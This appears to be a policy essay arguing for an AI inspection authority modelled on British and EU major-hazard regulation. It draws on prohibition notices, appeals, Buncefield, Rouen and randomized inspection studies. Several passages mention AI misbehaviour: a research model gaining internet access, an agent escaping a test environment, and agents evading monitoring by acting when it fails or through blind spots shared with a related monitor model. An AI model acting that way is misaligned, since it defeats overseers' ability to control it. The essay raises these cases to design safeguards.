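OpenAI has shown that a frontier developer can pause work on its most capable models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company stopped training and evaluating those models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI now trains frontier models without a live internet connection and has built a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

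The 35 seconds are counted from when someone gives the order, and it can take weeks to recognise that an order is needed, as it did at OpenAI before the Hugging Face intrusion came to light. The halt system also cannot undo what an agent has already done on someone else's computers, or stop a copy of the model that is running outside the company's control.

An inspector could check the halt system with a drill. The Seveso directive already requires operators and authorities to review and test emergency plans for upper-tier sites at least every three years. At a lab, the inspector could pick a harmless job without warning, order a halt and time how long the job takes to stop. Drills would need to be far more frequent than every three years because the developer's systems change quickly.

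OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and when to start again. British law would let an authority decide when work could restart. After a major rail accident, an inspector served a prohibition notice on a line where trains had already stopped running. The court in *Railtrack v Smallwood* held that the notice was lawful, even though services were unlikely to resume soon. A similar notice served on 20 September could have kept OpenAI's models idle until inspectors had checked the new safeguards.

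### Stopping too soon or too late

Some orders to stop work will turn out to be unnecessary. In one British case, an inspector found exposed conductors behind a switchboard in a high-voltage room, and the firm, Rotary Yorkshire, could not prove that day that they were not live. According to WorkNest, a consultancy, the inspector served a prohibition notice, and a test then showed there was no current. The Court of Appeal still upheld the notice in 2015, because it judged the notice by what the inspector knew or ought to have known at the time. Other companies have won their appeals. Gunnyeon, in *Appeal success shows importance of evidence*, describes one against a notice that had shut down operations on a North Sea oil rig.

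A company has 21 days to appeal to an employment tribunal, which can cancel, confirm or change the notice. HSE's *Tribunal decision* explains that the tribunal forms its own view, giving due weight to the inspector's expertise. Under the same guidance, tribunals should avoid hindsight, but the Supreme Court relaxed that rule in 2018 in a case brought by Chevron. It held that a tribunal may use later evidence, such as laboratory tests, to decide whether the danger existed when the inspector served the notice. Chevron's notice dated from 2013, so the dispute took the courts almost five years to settle.

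An AI developer could not wait that long. The 21 days allowed for lodging an appeal would cover nearly two model releases at Google DeepMind's autumn 2026 pace. A developer stopped by mistake could lose customers, staff and its lead over competitors, and a tribunal could not restore them. A tribunal can order a party that behaves unreasonably to pay legal costs, normally up to £20,000, but this would not compensate a developer for an idle computing cluster.

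A simple calculation shows why the speed of appeal matters. Let *W* be the cost of a needless stop, *L* the harm that a justified stop would prevent, and *p* the probability that the danger is real. Stopping is worthwhile on average if *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*, which means

p > W / (W + L)

Suppose a needless stop costs £200 million every two weeks and a real accident would cost £5 billion. If a court can correct a mistake within two weeks, *W* is £200 million, and the authority should stop the activity whenever the chance that the danger is real exceeds about 4 per cent. If an appeal takes a year, *W* rises to £5.2 billion and the threshold to about 51 per cent. These figures are invented, and nobody can estimate *p* or *L* for a frontier model with much confidence. But a fast appeal would let an authority act on weaker evidence without being reckless.

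An appeal suspends an improvement notice. HSE's *Notice of appeal* acknowledges that the conditions that led to the notice then continue, possibly beyond the original deadline. An AI developer could appeal against an order to improve its monitoring, then replace the model before the hearing. An AI law should keep urgent orders in force during an appeal, whether they require the company to stop something or to fix it.

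One workable arrangement would let the authority order an immediate stop, give the company a hearing within a week before a judge with technical advisers, and end the order after two weeks unless the judge extended it. The judge should be able to narrow an order as well as cancel it, for example by replacing a ban on a cluster with a ban on one model. The authority should also be able to withdraw its own mistaken orders without a judge's approval. Local Government Lawyer reports that an inspector needs a tribunal's order to withdraw an ordinary prohibition notice, whereas the COMAH authority can withdraw its notices by writing to the operator.

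### When the government has a quarrel with the company

A government could also stop a lab for reasons unrelated to safety. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows the danger. The company sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

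American courts have disagreed about whether this was lawful. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The court accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

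The designation did not stop Anthropic from training models. An official with the power to stop training could have threatened something much worse and called it a safety measure. This is the best argument for the court approval in Anthropic's bill.

British law gives some protection against this kind of pressure. Ministers may not direct HSE on enforcement in a particular case, and a notice under Regulation 23 must give reasons. An AI law could go further by requiring the authority to name the missing precaution and the published standard it relied on. The company could then compare its treatment with that of other developers. If the authority shut one lab for a fault it had tolerated at three others, a judge would have good reason to be suspicious. An American authority would need similar protection from the White House, especially if it belonged to a department whose head the president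 can dismiss.

Political pressure can also keep a dangerous lab open. A government might spare a company because it supplies the army, employs many voters or is ahead of a Chinese competitor. The word "must" in Regulation 23 gives officials a legal duty to point to when a minister would rather they did nothing. The duty would be easier to enforce if the authority had to publish a summary, without the company's secrets, of every serious deficiency it found and what it ordered.

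## Whether inspection prevents major accidents

Experiments in the United States show that inspections reduce ordinary workplace injuries. It is much harder to tell whether they also prevent explosions and toxic releases, because a country can go for years without a serious one.

### Major accidents per site

The full text of the European Commission's *Seveso III Implementation Report* (2025) counts 62 events in the European Union in 2019–2022 that met the legal criteria for a major accident. That is 15.5 a year at 11,059 sites, or 1.4 for every 1,000 sites. At that rate an average site would have one about every 700 years, though a big refinery is much more dangerous than a small warehouse. The report gives a higher average of just under 22 major accidents a year. That figure appears to include 24 near misses and one event classed as "other", which bring the total to 87, or 21.75 a year.

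The table uses the narrower count for earlier periods too.

| Period | Major accidents a year | Sites at end of period | Accidents a year per 1,000 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–2011 | 24.0 | 10,314 | 2.3 |
| 2012–2014 | 22.7 | 11,297 | 2.0 |
| 2015–2018 | 14.5 | 11,776 | 1.2 |
| 2019–2022 | 15.5 | 11,059 | 1.4 |

Late reporting explains part of the apparent improvement after 2014. Countries typically publish details of an accident between six months and two years after it happens, and the database leaves out accidents still under investigation. It shows 24 major accidents in 2021 and only six in 2022, and a real fall that large in one year is unlikely. Without 2022, the rate for the latest period rises to 1.7, not far below the rate for 2012–2014. The counts for 2016 to 2018 were probably incomplete for the same reason.

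Even the number of deaths is uncertain. The Commission reports 40 deaths for 2019–2022 in its text, all but one on site, but the yearly figures in its chart add up to 24.

### What countries have to report

An accident enters these statistics if it meets any of the criteria in Annex VI of the directive. One death is enough, as is €2 million of damage inside the site or €500,000 outside it. Other criteria cover injuries, evacuations, environmental damage and harm across a border. An accident also counts if it involves at least 5 per cent of the upper-tier threshold for a substance. For chlorine that is 1.25 tonnes, so a country must report a leak of that size even if it does no harm.

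The financial limits have not changed since 1996, so inflation gradually brings smaller accidents into the count. Countries may also differ in how thoroughly they report. In 2013 Focus on Enforcement put the number of reportable accidents in Britain at about five a year across around 950 sites. That is 5.3 per 1,000 sites, more than twice the European rate at the time. British sites may have been more dangerous, or British officials may have reported accidents more thoroughly.

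The Commission concludes from its data that the directive "significantly contributes to achieving a low frequency of major accidents". This may be true, but the data cannot show it, because the directive applies to every hazardous site in the Union and there are no similar sites without it for comparison. Britain's departure and the pandemic also changed which plants were in the figures and how hard they were running.

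The effect of inspection is even harder to isolate, because the directive also requires safety reports, emergency plans and limits on building near hazardous sites. The share of upper-tier sites with a yearly visit and the Commission's headline number of accidents both fell between the last two periods, but this does not show that fewer visits make plants safer.

The number of closures is more direct evidence that authorities find serious dangers. From 2019 to 2022, nine countries prohibited 67 sites from operating because the sites' precautions were seriously deficient. Some of those sites would probably have had a major accident otherwise, but there is no way to tell how many.

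### How a tank overflowed at Buncefield

On the evening of 10 December 2005, petrol began to flow by pipeline into Tank 912 at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London. At 3:05 the next morning the tank's gauge stuck, and the control room screen showed a constant level while the tank kept filling. Three alarms relied on the same gauge, so none of them sounded.

A separate switch should have closed the pipeline valves when the petrol got too high. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, an account of the causes published after the criminal trial, explains why it failed. The switch had a lever for testing it, and a padlock had to hold the lever in place afterwards. The contractors who installed the switch thought the padlock was only meant to prevent tampering and left it off, so the lever could drop into a position that disabled the switch. The screen also had an emergency stop button,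 but nobody had ever connected it.

By 5:37 petrol was pouring from the roof of the tank. More than 250,000 litres escaped, and the vapour formed a cloud about 360 metres across. The cloud exploded at 6:01, probably when the fire-hose pump sparked as it started. The fire burned for five days. More than 40 people were injured but nobody died, largely because the industrial estate next door was almost empty early on Sunday. The Environment Agency's *Buncefield* (2025) puts the cost at over £1 billion, which makes it Britain's most expensive industrial accident.

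The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors often freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle again, but they did not record these faults in the defect log, so the operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck. One supervisor had asked for a back-up switch because the gauge was so unreliable.

### What the authority had checked

The site's operator, Hertfordshire Oil Storage, entered the upper tier after the rules changed in 2002 and had to submit a safety report by July 2003. *The Buncefield Incident* (Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board, 2008) states that the authority had not finished assessing the report when the depot exploded, almost two and a half years after that deadline.

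Finishing the assessment might not have helped. A contractor had written the report, and the operator's board never examined it. The report stated that the walls around the tanks, meant to hold spilled fuel, complied with industry codes, but their joints were neither watertight nor fireproof. At the neighbouring site, run by British Pipeline Agency, the authority had completed its assessment, and the wall around a tank leaked through its joints there too.

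Independent auditors had also visited Hertfordshire Oil Storage's site. In 2004 they sensibly recommended checking that contractors were competent, but the operator appears to have done little about it. According to the COMAH Competent Authority, the audits checked whether the company had a safety system, but not whether staff used it or whether it worked.

An inspector who checked the overfill protection at the tank as well as on paper would have had a better chance of finding the faults. The defect log would have looked reassuring, but supervisors could have described the sticking gauge. The problem with the switch would have been harder to recognize. An inspector watching a test might have noticed that the padlock was missing, but would also have had to know what it was for, and the installers themselves did not know.

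The investigation board also had to review how HSE and the Environment Agency had regulated the depot. SHP's *SHE11* (2011), a trade magazine's report from a safety conference, describes a 77-page review with 38 recommendations that was still unpublished more than five years after the explosion. Roy Tozer, a lawyer who had represented the oil company Total, argued that the public should see it. HSE's *Buncefield response* now lists the board's report on HSE's policies and procedures as available from the National Archives. The authority's own account of the causes has chapters on the operators and their contractors but none on its inspections. An AI authority should have to publish a review of its own work after any serious accident at a lab it inspects, so that others can learn what its inspectors missed.

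The changes that followed suggest where the authority thought it had been weak. Focus on Enforcement reports that the authority moved staff from assessing safety reports in the office to working on site, and involved specialists in planning inspections. The priority topics and scores that inspectors use today also came from this period. Regulators, companies and trade unions also agreed new standards for fuel depots, which covered all 25 of the board's recommendations on their design and operation.

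The Environment Agency credits this work with making sites safer, and notes that no COMAH site has had an accident with serious environmental effects beyond its boundary in 13 years. That record is encouraging, but it is also compatible, if only just, with an average of one such accident about every four years. If these accidents happened at random at an average rate of 0.23 a year, the chance of none in 13 years would be e^(−13 × 0.23), or about 5 per cent.

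### The fire at Rouen

Lubrizol's chemical plant in Rouen, in northern France, was an upper-tier site that made lubricant additives. In 2013 it leaked a foul-smelling gas that people noticed as far away as Paris and southern England. By the French government's count, inspectors visited the plant about 40 times between then and 2019, far more often than the directive requires.

On 26 September 2019 a fire at the plant and a neighbouring warehouse burned more than 9,000 tonnes of products. Nobody died, but soot fell on the city and on farmland, and the authorities temporarily banned sales of milk and crops from a large area. When inspectors returned, they found enough faults in the plant's fire precautions for the prefect, the government's local representative, to issue a formal notice.

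Some of the danger was outside the plant that inspectors had visited so often. The warehouse next door belonged to another company and was supervised much less closely, although it held large amounts of combustible goods, some of them Lubrizol's. French inspectors also did not routinely see the reports of insurers, who visit such plants and recommend improvements. Since 2020, operators have had to make insurers' findings and recommendations available to inspectors. An AI law should include a similar rule for the reports of outside evaluators and security firms, who may have found a weakness months before an inspector arrives.

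In February 2020 the French government set a target of increasing inspections by 50 per cent by 2022, from about 18,000 a year across all the industrial sites it regulates. The number of visits rose, but that does not show that the sites became safer. Lubrizol's plant had already been visited 40 times, and inspecting its neighbour would probably have helped more than another visit to the plant. The government also ordered checks on sites close to Seveso plants.

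### An experiment with random inspections

The best evidence that inspection makes workplaces safer comes from California, where the state's safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have chosen but did not. Because the choice was random, later differences between the two groups were probably due to the inspections.

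Injuries that led to a compensation claim fell by 9.4 per cent at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of those injuries fell by 26 per cent. The researchers estimated the savings at about $355,000 per inspection over five years. They found no sign that inspected companies lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close.

Later research mostly supports this result. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) found that each random inspection by the federal agency prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9 per cent. *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Li and Singleton, 2019) compared workplaces just above and just below the injury rate that put them on the agency's inspection list. Those just above it had fewer injuries that kept people from their normal work in the following year,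 but the study found no effect after that. A review of earlier studies by Tompa and colleagues (2016) found strong evidence that inspections leading to penalties reduce injuries, and moderate evidence that inspections without penalties do not. If that also holds for AI, evaluators who can only advise a developer may achieve much less than inspectors who can issue orders.

### Why injuries say little about disasters

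A company can reduce its injury rate without making a major accident less likely. Most workplace injuries are falls, cuts and strains, and an inspector can prevent some of them by asking for a guard or a handrail. A tank can overflow because a gauge sticks and a switch does not work, but these faults may injure nobody for years. At Buncefield, the safety system focused too much on injuries to individual workers and too little on keeping petrol in the tanks. BP made a similar mistake at its refinery in Texas City, where an explosion killed 15 people in March 2005. A panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found that BP had taken its improving injury rate as a sign that the plant itself was safe.

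An experiment could in theory show whether inspection prevents major accidents, but it would take too long. Suppose the European Union inspected only a random half of its sites, and inspection prevented 9.4 per cent of major accidents, the same share as for injuries in California. The uninspected half would have about 7.75 major accidents a year and the inspected half about 7.0. These numbers vary so much by chance that the experiment would need to run for roughly 220 years to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If inspection prevented half of all major accidents, the experiment would still take about six years, and no government would leave 5,500 hazardous sites uninspected for that long.

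Inspection probably prevents some major accidents, because inspectors find dangerous faults and make operators correct them, as they did at ExxonMobil's leaking plant in Fife. But nobody knows how many accidents inspection prevents, so a legislature that creates an AI inspectorate should not expect proof that it works.

### What to count when accidents are rare

AI developers have even fewer accidents to learn from than chemical companies. The intrusion at Hugging Face is one of a handful of documented cases, and it caused little damage. An authority would have too few accidents for useful statistics, so it would have to count the smaller failures that come before an accident.

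At Buncefield, the gauge stuck 14 times in 102 days, or about once a week. Suppose, as an invented figure, that one time in 20 it stuck while the tank was nearly full and nobody noticed. The switch would then have to prevent an overflow about 2.5 times a year. If the switch failed once in every 100 attempts, the tank would overflow about once in 40 years. With the switch disabled, it would overflow about every five months. A manager who knew how often the gauge stuck and whether the switch worked could have seen the danger before any spill.

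An AI authority could collect comparable figures from developers.

| At a fuel depot | At an AI developer | How the figure could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Times a gauge sticks | Hours when the monitoring of agents is not working | Staff restart it and record nothing |
| Tests in which a shut-off switch fails | Share of staged sabotage attempts that monitoring misses | A real attempt may be subtler |
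| Tanks filled above the alarm level | Actions by agents beyond their approved permissions | The permissions may be so broad that agents never exceed them |
| Overdue repairs | Days that a known fault stays uncorrected | Staff mark the fault as corrected when it is not |

Multiplying failure rates, as in the Buncefield example, is less reliable for AI because it assumes that safeguards fail independently. An AI agent could avoid detection by waiting to act until its monitoring stopped working. A developer may also use closely related models as the agent and its monitor, and both could have the same blind spot. Inspectors should therefore test safeguards together as well as one at a time.

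Near misses are another measure that can be used in place of accidents, but authorities often fail to record them. Around 2013, the British authority recorded about 100 serious incidents a year at COMAH sites, compared with about five accidents a year that it had to report to the European Union. About half of those incidents could have led to something bigger. The European database, by contrast, holds fewer near misses than major accidents for 2019–2022, although near misses must be far more common. Countries have to report a near miss only if they consider it of particular technical interest, and they evidently don't report most of them.

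A law that requires AI developers to report near misses, such as an agent's escape from a test environment, should protect them from penalties for reporting, but not for hiding an incident or failing to fix the fault. The number of reports would still be hard to interpret, because a developer that reports 50 near misses may be careless or may be looking harder than a competitor that reports two. Inspectors could tell the difference by searching a sample of both companies' logs for unreported incidents.

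These smaller failures are common enough for experiments. An authority could randomly choose half of the teams at each developer, inspect how they approve agents' permissions, and return six months later to compare the number of unapproved permissions in both halves. It would need to compare teams because there are only about six frontier developers, too few to copy the California study by inspecting three and leaving three alone. Inspected teams might warn the others, which would make the effect look smaller than it was. A clear difference would still show that inspection changes how people work, but not that this change prevents a catastrophe.

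### The danger of a clean report

An inspection that finds nothing is reassuring only if it would probably have found a fault if there were one. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a developer's monitoring has a serious fault. If inspectors would find such a fault half the time, a clean report lowers the chance to about 11 per cent. If they would find it one time in ten, the chance falls only to about 18 per cent.

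A clean report from weak inspectors could increase the danger. If the company responded by letting its agents do twice as much unsupervised work, the expected harm from the fault would rise by over 80 per cent, because the agents would have twice as many opportunities to cause harm and the chance of a fault would be almost the same. At the 2011 safety conference, Tozer warned operators of hazardous sites about this kind of trust in inspections.

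An authority could test its inspectors by planting faults in safeguards as well as in logs. If the company agreed, a few engineers could disable a safeguard in an isolated copy of its systems without telling the inspectors. If the inspectors missed most of the planted faults, the authority would know that a report of no faults was weak evidence that there were none. It should publish the detection rate for each kind of fault next to its conclusions, and state which teams, models and safeguards the inspectors did not examine.
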